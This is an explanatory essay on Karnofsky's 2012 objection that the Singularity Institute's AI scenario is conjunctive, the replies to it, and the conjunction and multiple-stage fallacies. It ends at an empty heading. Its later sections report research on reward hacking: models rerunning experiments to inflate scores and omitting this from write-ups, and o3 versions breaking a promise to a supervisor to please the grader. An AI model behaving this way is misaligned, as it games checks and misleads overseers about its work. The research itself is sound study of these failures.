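# Karnofsky's 2012 objection that the Singularity Institute's AI scenario is conjunctive

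## What did Karnofsky's third objection claim?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (SI), a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The third of his three main objections to SI's reasoning was that its scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". He meant that SI's work would matter only if many separate things were all true, which he thought very unlikely. Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of SI replied that summer. People who estimate the risk from AI still disagree about whether a catastrophe would require a long chain of conditions or could happen in many different ways.

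Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 and first encountered the Singularity Institute's (SI's) ideas that year, according to Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 Open Philanthropy retrospective in which he also withdraws much of what he wrote in 2012. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky had founded SI in 2000 (EA Forum, 2022), and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). GiveWell mostly looked for outstanding international aid charities, so SI was outside its scope, but readers kept asking about it. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that SI was not a strong opportunity for donors. In September 2011, he announced a new arm of GiveWell's research, open to giving opportunities of any kind, in *Announcing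 GiveWell Labs* (2011). SI now qualified for a full evaluation, and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* Karnofsky explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. He posted the critique on the discussion site Less Wrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. GiveWell stood behind the decision, but he said the arguments were his alone.

### SI's case in six steps

Karnofsky thought SI's published arguments too vague to rebut tightly, so he began with his own summary of what SI believed:

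1. There is some chance that someone will create an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the next 20 to 100 years. By AGI he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score.
3. Its intelligence will make it so powerful that it can reshape the world to raise that score, and humans will be unable to stop it.
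4. Its utility function therefore has to fit reasonably well with what humans want. An AGI with such a "Friendly" function would improve the world by human standards. One with an "Unfriendly" function would essentially wipe out humanity, or do worse.
5. Unless its makers take great care, the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop "Friendliness theory", a theory of how to give an AGI goals compatible with human wishes. Whoever developed it could build a Friendly AGI or pass the theory on to others who were building one.

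The summary describes a danger and then a remedy. Someone could fully accept the danger and still doubt that a theory written in the 2010s would be useful when an AGI finally arrived, and most of Karnofsky's third objection concerns that doubt. His other two objections were that even an AGI with a carefully designed Friendly function would be extraordinarily dangerous, and that SI had ignored the difference between "tools" and "agents". A tool in his sense, like Google Maps, calculates the best option and displays it for a person to use or discard, whereas an agent carries out the option it calculates.

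### Conjunctive and disjunctive claims

A conjunctive claim is true only if several things are all true. A disjunctive claim is true if at least one of several things is true. For two things A and B, the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose a traveller has to change trains. Her first train runs on time with probability 0.8, and if it does, she makes her connection with probability 0.9. The chance that both go well is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance that at least one goes wrong, a disjunctive claim, is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

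Karnofsky thought SI's work needed several conditions that do not appear in the six steps, and that the failure of any one of them would make Friendliness theory moot. A conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable part, so finding that an argument needs another condition can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

### The discrete jump

The main unstated condition was what Karnofsky called a "discrete jump" to AGI. He pointed out that computers were already far more intelligent than humans in some ways, and that the range of fields in which specialised AI outdid people seemed to be growing steadily. If that growth continues, people will have very powerful specialised tools well before anyone has a machine that outdoes humans at everything. Friendliness theory matters most if AGI instead arrives before those tools, in a world much like the one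 in which the theory was developed. Karnofsky thought such a jump was unlikely and had seen no public argument for it.

The idea is close to a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Karnofsky was also asking about the period before AGI, and whether specialised AI would change the situation first. He had already discussed much of this in May and June 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and SI donor. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) gives a paraphrased transcript of their call and the emails that followed, and explains several points more fully than the 2012 post does.

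The theory could become moot if specialised tools make people much better at preparing for AGI. On the call, Karnofsky said he expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a human working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer did so alone. In a later email he imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and would quickly surpass everything SI had written. He concluded that anyone who tries to produce knowledge that will be useful only once society can build an AGI is probably wasting their time, because by then somebody will have a far more efficient tool for producing it.

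Tallinn granted that this was possible. But he objected that Karnofsky could not simply postulate a team with such tools, any more than one could postulate an asteroid strike that afternoon. He added that the developers of specialised AI he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem. Tallinn's point has some force, since better tools help with preparation only if somebody chooses to use them for it. The two men did not differ much over timing. Tallinn put at least 10% on AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky, whose claim was about the order in which technologies would appear, called that estimate not unreasonable.

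The tools might also change the world so much that present-day thinking about AGI no longer applied to it. Here the 2012 post repeats a comparison from the call with Tallinn, in which Karnofsky said that some of SI's work reminded him of someone setting out to design Facebook before anyone used the internet, or before there were computers. Such a designer would not know what the product will run on or what people will want from it. In the emails, Karnofsky gave a harsher version, in which a team with specialised AI develops superweapons, takes control of the world's resources and stops all other AI projects. Tallinn replied to the Facebook comparison that he did not see the matter as an ordinary engineering project. He put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, for whom even a badly timed search for a cure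 is better than doing nothing.

Karnofsky suggested that even with a sudden jump, the theory might not be useful, because a project that succeeded in making an intelligent machine might make a friendly one along the way. He reasoned that programmers often have no test for intelligence apart from whether the program does what seems good to them. As far as he could tell, the only way to judge the intelligence of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was to see whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and the only way to judge that of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was to see how helpful it was.

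This claim directly contradicts the fifth step of the summary, and it is the least supported part of the objection. Karnofsky offers it as an impression. Both of his examples are narrow products whose mistakes a user could notice and ignore, whereas SI was worried about a machine that nobody could stop. Behaviour that seems good to a programmer during development may also be a poor guide to what such a machine would do later.

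Karnofsky also argued from the tool–agent distinction. He told Tallinn that if an AGI did appear suddenly, he expected it to be a tool like Google Maps but vastly more capable, which could itself help solve the problem SI was working on.

### What "over 90%" refers to

Karnofsky ends the objection by estimating a probability of over 90% that SI's concept of Friendly versus Unfriendly goals will turn out to be "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant from the standpoint of the relevant future". This estimate is about whether SI's way of dividing up the problem will still make sense or matter later on, not whether AI will be safe.

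Elsewhere in the post, under his first objection, Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that SI has built an AGI it believes to be Friendly, that it has a formal argument for this, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. SI then switches the machine on. He puts the probability of an outcome as bad as one from an Unfriendly AGI at more than 90%. This figure is conditional on somebody building and launching such a machine, so it is consistent with the first figure. Karnofsky concludes from the two that SI's theory will most likely have no effect, and that if it does have one, it will raise the risk of human extinction.

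He also called reducing existential risk (here, threats that could end in human extinction) a relatively promising cause for philanthropy. He suggested that donors determined to give to it could put their money in a fund reserved for that purpose instead of giving it to SI. He had taken much the same position in a February 2011 interview with SI's staff, in which he agreed that Unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that SI's specific work would help (Karnofsky 2011).

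The emails to Tallinn give the clearest example of a dangerous future in which SI's theory is irrelevant. Karnofsky agreed that an AGI like Google Maps would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He feared that a person would use it to take control of the world. A greedy or malicious user would have no interest in Friendliness theory, so the theory would do little to prevent the disaster.

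The objection shifts between two targets. It opens with the relevance of Friendliness *theory* and closes with a probability about the *distinction* between Friendly and Unfriendly goals. Better tools for preparing could easily make a theory obsolete while leaving the distinction as important as ever, since the better-equipped researchers would presumably still care what an AGI was trying to do. The argument from specialised tools supports the claim that SI's theory will be superseded, but it gives much less support to the closing probability as Karnofsky worded it. To support that probability, he needs the world to change beyond recognition, friendliness to come along with intelligence, or the concept to be confused from the start. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this last possibility on the 2011 call. He found SI's framework so vague that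 he thought its concepts would most likely not apply at all to what happened.

### A structure without a calculation

Karnofsky gives a single overall figure at the end of the objection, and does not assign probabilities to separate conditions and multiply them. He introduces the ways in which Friendliness theory could become irrelevant with "one possible scenario" and "perhaps". Nothing in the post suggests that he reached his figure by multiplying, though a reader could get a similar one that way with invented inputs. If the theory needs three conditions to hold, and each has a probability of 0.46 given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 0.097, which leaves just over 90% for irrelevance. Karnofsky's own reason is more general. He argues that people know very little about how AI will develop and that the most likely futures are ones nobody has thought of, which is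 a reason to doubt any specific forecast, including a forecast that things will go well.

A year earlier, in June 2011, Karnofsky had told Tallinn that putting a number on a probability he had little sense of could make his message less clear. Tallinn then argued that Karnofsky's own position was conjunctive. As he restated it, that position required that the first AGI be of the Google Maps kind, that it have no harmful side effects, and that nobody use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this a probability of less than 10% based on what he called the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1% after further evidence.

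Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position. He thought it most likely that specialised AI would make SI's work moot before any AGI existed. He also thought the whole framework could well be wrong, and he assigned relatively little probability to AGI of any kind. He doubted that he and Tallinn disagreed about the mathematics of conjunctions, but wrote that they had no well-defined probabilities to work with and that anyone can rephrase any prediction to sound like a product of indefinitely many conditions. The scenario in which SI's work proved useful looked to him like a long list of questionable conditions, as his own scenario did to Tallinn.

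## How did Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky reply, and how has the objection fared?

Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, replied on 10 July 2012. He had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and told him that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect for reasons SI had never clearly explained in writing. He put the third objection in the second group. In the heading of his answer, he reversed Karnofsky's wording and claimed that SI's mission assumes a scenario that is "far less conjunctive" than it first appears.

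Karnofsky had pictured SI writing a theory and hoping it would later prove useful. Muehlhauser said this misunderstood what a Friendly AI team was for. Part of the team's expertise would be judging which research was likely to stay relevant as AI developed, so it would not stick to one approach regardless. He said the team also did not need to know how somebody would build an AGI thirty years later. In his view, an AGI of any design would be a mathematical object with large consequences, and SI wanted people who could work out how such objects would affect the things humans value.

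Muehlhauser also denied that the case depended on a hard takeoff. He admitted that SI had invited the misunderstanding, since it called itself the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had spent years arguing for a hard takeoff, and SI's research summary was about AI that improves itself. The case he offered instead has four steps:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks. People can copy and modify them easily, which would make them economically dominant even without other advantages, and there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level.
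2. These machines will not necessarily do things people like. It is very hard to get an autonomous AI to do exactly what one wants, and companies will have strong commercial reasons to turn advisory tools into autonomous agents.
3. People can improve the odds, for example through research on safe design, on ways to limit and control AIs, and on getting rival developers to coordinate.
4. They should start now. The technical problems may take a long time to solve, the market rewards building AI more than it rewards care, AI may not be far off, and the transition could be quick.

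One reason he gave for a quick transition was a "computing overhang". Hardware may become powerful enough for AGI long before anyone works out the software. Once somebody does, plenty of machines will be available to run it, and the world could go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as the program can spread. Machines could then become dominant very quickly even if none became cleverer than the first. The fourth step does not depend on this, because slow research and bad incentives would be reason enough to start early.

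### The specialist in Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already published his answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He discusses only one of Karnofsky's subjects, software that advises but does not act, and leaves the others to his colleagues. He does not answer the charge that SI's scenario is conjunctive, but Muehlhauser's answer relies on the post to describe what a Friendly AI specialist knows.

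Yudkowsky described a specialist who can predict how an AI would behave from the mathematics of its design. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Someone who reads the equations, and not just the English around them, can see that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward channel. They can also see that it might drop an anvil on its own head, because it assumes a boundary between itself and its environment. Yudkowsky thought that building a tool AI would need the same skill. Its builders would still have to specify mathematically what the user wants and how to explain a plan to the user, and the English phrase "just make suggestions" hides most of that difficulty. He compared Karnofsky's view to the idea that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do the same for bananas.

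The post does touch on the third objection once. Yudkowsky wrote that building Karnofsky's "philosopher AI" would amount to solving the Friendly AI problem, since its owners could ask it what AI to build. He also saw no clear way to write a program that *knowably* gives the right answers to philosophical puzzles unless the programmers already had them. Chess is different, because the programmers understand what work the program is doing even when they cannot predict its moves.

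In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that programmers take an efficient approximation of AIXI and have it print its best plan without carrying the plan out. They would question it about the plan's effects and adjust its goal until the plans looked safe. He thought this experimental approach would be better than developing a theory before anyone had a working AGI. Yudkowsky answered that the first step already contained an unsolved problem. Nobody can tell how AIXI's internal programs represent the world, so its users can give it goals about its own sense data but not about anything outside it. This is a serious difficulty for AIXI but a weaker objection to Karnofsky's general preference for experiment, because other designs may not share the problem.

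### Is the broader case less conjunctive?

Muehlhauser's four steps are still a conjunction, since the recommendation to start now follows only if the first three steps hold. If each of those three has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, all three hold with a probability of about 0.73. But Muehlhauser did improve the argument by replacing strong claims with weaker ones, which are at least as probable. For example, machines would eventually perform most tasks if an AGI arrived in a sudden jump and took over most work, but they could also come to perform most tasks without any jump.

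But a donor has to decide about one organisation and its research, which the four steps don't cover. Suppose she accepts the 0.73 and thinks that, if the steps are right, SI's planned theory has a one in ten chance of mattering. Multiplying the two gives about 0.07, so she again thinks there is a more than 90% chance that the theory won't matter. Her doubts are about as large as before, but they now concern the research programme rather than the scenario.

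Muehlhauser could answer that the team was free to drop a theory that stopped looking useful. The donor would then be relying on the team's judgement. Muehlhauser's remark that an AGI will be a mathematical object gives her little help in deciding whether to do so, because a payroll program is a mathematical object too. She still would not know which mathematics will matter, or whether anyone can learn it decades ahead.

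Karnofsky's rejoinder, which he posted under Muehlhauser's reply, starts from this problem. He distinguished three missions that SI might have:

- assembling a team to build a Friendly AGI;
- developing a theory that other builders could use;
- doing whatever reduces the risks from AGI.

He granted that his criticism had less force against the broadest of these, but argued that a broader mission raises the standard an organisation must meet. Outsiders can compare a group that has a narrow task with others doing the same work, hold it to deliverables and criticise its output. When the mission is as wide as "reduce the risks", a donor has much less to check and so needs to be highly confident in the people.

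Muehlhauser defended SI's people mainly by citing Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction, which had caught the attention of many mathematicians and computer scientists, and SI's annual conference. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. A commenter, Wei Dai, then asked him to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to say how likely one was to appear within ten years if SI's donors put their money into a fund instead. The question was fair, because a standard may be correct and still leave the work undone if no existing group can meet it.

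SI's later description of itself was also narrower than Muehlhauser's defence. In a discussion with Karnofsky, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness and that the institute's mission was to "just go do it". His strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems in the way. This is much closer to the first two missions on Karnofsky's list than to the third, and his objection still mostly holds against those two.

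### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, reported that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting work on AI risk. For years he had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise shared SI's worries. He had assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give, and his best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents.

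In his longer Open Philanthropy retrospective, Karnofsky describes how he abandoned that assumption. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people who worked on machine learning, and came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as MIRI, but more carefully. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it drew a good deal of favourable attention, and he found none of the critics' arguments compelling. He saw no AI researcher use his tool–agent argument. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

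He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it for good results, and thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. This was a substantial retreat from 2012, when he expected an AGI to be a tool by default.

None of these reasons is about conjunctions. But in the retrospective, Karnofsky does soften the general doubt about forecasting behind his third objection. By 2016 he had looked at the record of long-term predictions and found them far from mostly correct, but not so unreliable that forecasting the long-term future seemed futile. He had also grown less pessimistic about ideas that rest on reasoning alone, with no chance to try something and adjust. He said he still had a good deal of sympathy for people who held his former views.

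Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to the organisation, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The podcast Clearer Thinking lists him as a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. He therefore has a professional stake in the view that preparing for advanced AI is worthwhile. But he might have approved of this kind of work in 2012, because the company can test its models and revise the safeguards as it learns.

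### Have tools overtaken the theory?

Karnofsky expected specialised tools to make SI's theory obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He was right that there would be a long period between the AI of 2012 and a machine that outdoes people at everything. AI agents can now do much of the software engineering that AI research requires. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for its employees. Karnofsky was less right that the tools would be specialised, since the leading systems are general-purpose models, and people increasingly use them as agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

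*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, examines how much these systems could add to research. Owen and Bye tested whether an AI could make a discovery comparable to a recent human one that it had never seen. The human discovery was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked each to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

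Neither model came close to the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, also fell short of the human technique.

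This test covered one technique, and developers have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation group METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. So Karnofsky's prediction has not come true yet, but it could soon.

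But it would take more than fast research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that evaluations of AI research have mostly used narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify. Epoch's researchers could catch inflated scores for training techniques by checking the experiments, but a theory of what goals an AI should have produces no score. If a philosopher AI had the habits of Fable 5 and Sol, its users would struggle to notice. This is a practical version of Yudkowsky's 2012 question about how anyone would know that its answers were right. Tallinn's 2011 reservation also still applies, since somebody has to choose to use the tools for safety.

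### Has the world outgrown the theory?

Karnofsky's comparison with designing Facebook before the internet has held up fairly well as applied to SI's theory. The developers of today's leading models train a large network on text and then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. They do not write a utility function, so a theory about which function to write has no obvious place in this procedure.

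The worry behind the theory has carried over much better. Yudkowsky's specialist saw that AIXI would try to control its reward channel. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in language models, which is whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader will reward. This is a version of the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. So far, Karnofsky's prediction that this distinction would not matter looks wrong, although "the relevant future" he had in mind may still lie ahead.

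### Does friendliness come with intelligence?

The same study tests fairly directly Karnofsky's suggestion that a successful AGI project might produce friendliness along the way. Højmark and colleagues examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. If greater ability brought the intended goals with it, later versions should have given more weight to what their developers wanted, or at least no less.

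Ordinary tests cannot settle this, because a model that acts to please its grader and a model that pursues its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

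| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader far more closely, and its written reasoning often stated this. The average tendency to favour the grader across 14 coding tests also rose during training. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader. It is therefore unlikely that later versions had just become more likely to accept whatever was in the documents.

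The result calls for caution, because the rise was stronger in some tests than in others and all of these versions come from a single training run. In the earlier version, both sets of documents also had the side effect of pushing promise-breaking well below its starting rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Even so, the result counts against Karnofsky. The programmer in his argument is in effect a grader, judging a program by whether its behaviour seems good. A model can learn to produce what seems good to the grader without acquiring the aims behind the test, and a programmer who judged it only by its helpfulness would see no difference.

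Developers give their models safety training before release, but it is not yet settled whether that closes the gap. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual methods will be enough. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets a high score, so training has nothing to correct. Punishing the model when it misbehaves may only teach it more about what graders reward in particular settings.

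## When does multiplying the steps of a scenario mislead?

Karnofsky thought SI's scenario was more conjunctive than it looked, and psychologists have good evidence that people often overlook this in detailed stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a description of an invented woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

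Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each statement matched the description of Linda. When they removed the description and called her just a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. To check whether students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", they had 119 other students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way. Of these students, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Training in statistics helped a good deal. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale.

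A 1982 test of 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, is closer to Karnofsky's complaint. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the less probable scenario got an estimate more than three times as high.

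People therefore have reason to trust a detailed scenario less than they are inclined to. But these experiments do not show how much less, and someone who tries to correct the mistake by listing every step and multiplying the probabilities can end up with an estimate that is too low.

### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky named this overcorrection in his 2016 Facebook post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Someone commits it by dividing an event into stages, giving each a probability, multiplying them into a small number, and appealing to the conjunction fallacy to make the result look careful.

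His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination: the early free-for-all, the scrutiny after it, the first state contests, the thinning of the field, collecting delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 0.016, which he reported as 2%.

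By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's logic then implied a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable, since Trump's rise surprised many people. He objected to the 25% that the method implied after Trump had passed four stages.

Yudkowsky blamed this mainly on a failure to condition on the earlier stages. He guessed that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a candidate who had already beaten expectations for months. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a candidate is weak and passes each of six stages with probability 0.3, and a 10% chance that he is strong and passes each with probability 0.9. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the forecaster uses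 0.36 for all six stages, she gets about 0.2%. But weak candidates rarely pass four stages, so a candidate who has passed four is strong with probability 0.9, and his chance of passing the last two is about 74%. The correct probability of passing all six, judged from the start, is about 5.4%, some 25 times her answer.

The rule is not easy to follow, even for people who know it. Yudkowsky suspected that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through it.

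Yudkowsky named two further errors. One is forgetting that there may be another way to reach a stage, so that some of the listed steps are not required. He did not think this had hurt Silver's forecast much, although Trump went on to collect enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, which made the sixth stage largely irrelevant. The other is preferring middling probabilities. Someone unwilling to go above 80% for any step will give a ten-step story at most an 11% chance, whatever the story is, and a motivated sceptic can exploit this by adding steps. Yudkowsky thought readers who had learned to fear overconfidence were especially prone to this error, because the market price implied something like 90% for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% for the other, and those figures would have seemed rash without a market price to support them.

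One commenter objected that overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence. But multiplying the steps can produce both at once, since several modest-sounding guesses can multiply into an extremely confident conclusion.

The Silver case is weaker evidence than it looks. It is one forecast, which Yudkowsky picked after the result had surprised people. By March, market prices also reflected everything that had happened in the race, including how Trump had passed his four stages. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, offer a check that does not depend on hindsight. Each of the 17 original candidates faced similar hurdles, so the same method would give each of them about 2%. Those chances add up to roughly a third, but they should add up to 100% because somebody has to win. An equal share would have been about 6%, and Trump was leading the polls.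 Silver could reply that some of his stages applied only to Trump, but he would then have to say which rivals had the missing probability.

Silver later suggested that he should have started from 10–12%, according to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). A modest change would have been enough to get there, since six stages at 69% each give about 11%.

### Is it wrong to multiply?

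The product rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate conditional probabilities well enough to use it. Yudkowsky thought they mostly could not. He said he had never used this style of reasoning, and he advised others against it.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote in the original explained. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed.

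Kaufman had also looked for alternative routes, such as reviving the frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He gave this a probability of less than 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. But he admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

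He granted that it is very hard to imagine properly that several unlikely things have already gone well. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave an example from cryonics. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason such as cryonics having become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to rethink about 30 estimates in this way. His footnote shows that he asked himself the right questions, but not whether he adjusted his estimates enough.

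Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, by estimating the share who complete each step and multiplying. He said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure how many customers complete each step and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for a chain of events that has never happened.

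Good forecasters break questions down. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "superforecasters" for people with unusually strong records in forecasting tournaments, and his *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* tells readers to divide hard problems into tractable ones. Someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think this inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and those forecasters may have done well for other reasons.

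Experiments give only qualified support for breaking an estimate into parts. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated quantities. Breaking the estimate into factors improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but did not help on six others. An AI catastrophe is also uncertain, but estimating the probability of a single event differs from estimating a large unknown quantity. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review of the research on forecasting, concludes that there is little evidence on the practice.

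In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide for forecasters, MacGregor warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors, which closely fits Yudkowsky's complaint. Suppose the right probability for each of six steps is 0.8, which gives 26% for the whole scenario. A forecaster who guesses 0.9 for three steps and 0.7 for the other three gets 25%, because her errors nearly cancel. If she is a little too cautious about every step and guesses 0.7 for all six, her errors compound and she gets 12%.

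### Stages that share a cause

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), by the Less Wrong user AronT, discusses correlation. AronT thought critics had made too much of the routes to an outcome that a multiplied estimate leaves out. Multiplying the probabilities of three stages gives the probability that all three happen, but a forecaster usually wants the probability of the last one, which might also happen without the others. The number of omitted combinations grows very fast as stages are added, but AronT expected most of them to contribute little, even in an estimate like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's of the risk of an AI takeover. AronT's reason was that the final event would usually come about through the listed stages.

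The more serious problem, on this view, is that the stages are more closely linked than forecasters realise. A Less Wrong commenter gave an extreme example. A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times puts the chance of drawing 100 blue beans at about 2 in 10⁴⁸. But if the first bean is blue, all the others must be too, so the chance is actually 1/3. The calculation is wrong only because it treats the draws as unrelated, since all 100 draws are required and no alternative route has been left out.

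Several estimates in a forecast can depend on the same unstated belief. Someone who believes that technology always advances gradually may use that belief to judge both how hard it will be to control AI and whether an AI could take over. If the belief is wrong, both estimates will be wrong. AronT argued that when people suppose an earlier stage has happened, they tend to change their view of that stage but not the underlying belief.

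The same can happen even when a forecaster has separate reasons for each estimate. AronT compared her to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday he should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if he has found no flaw in his analysis, because the market has been right three times. Similarly, if the early stages of an AI scenario happen as its supporters predicted and against the forecaster's expectations, she should trust the supporters more about the later stages.

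This is a good reason to revise the later probabilities upwards, but it doesn't determine by how much. It is also weaker when both sides expected the early stages to happen, because their happening is then not evidence for either side. An early stage can also make the next one less likely. For example, an early accident with an AI might frighten people into taking better precautions. AronT was about 75% confident in the argument and had seen no good evidence that multiplying generally gives answers that are too low.

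### Listing ways instead of steps

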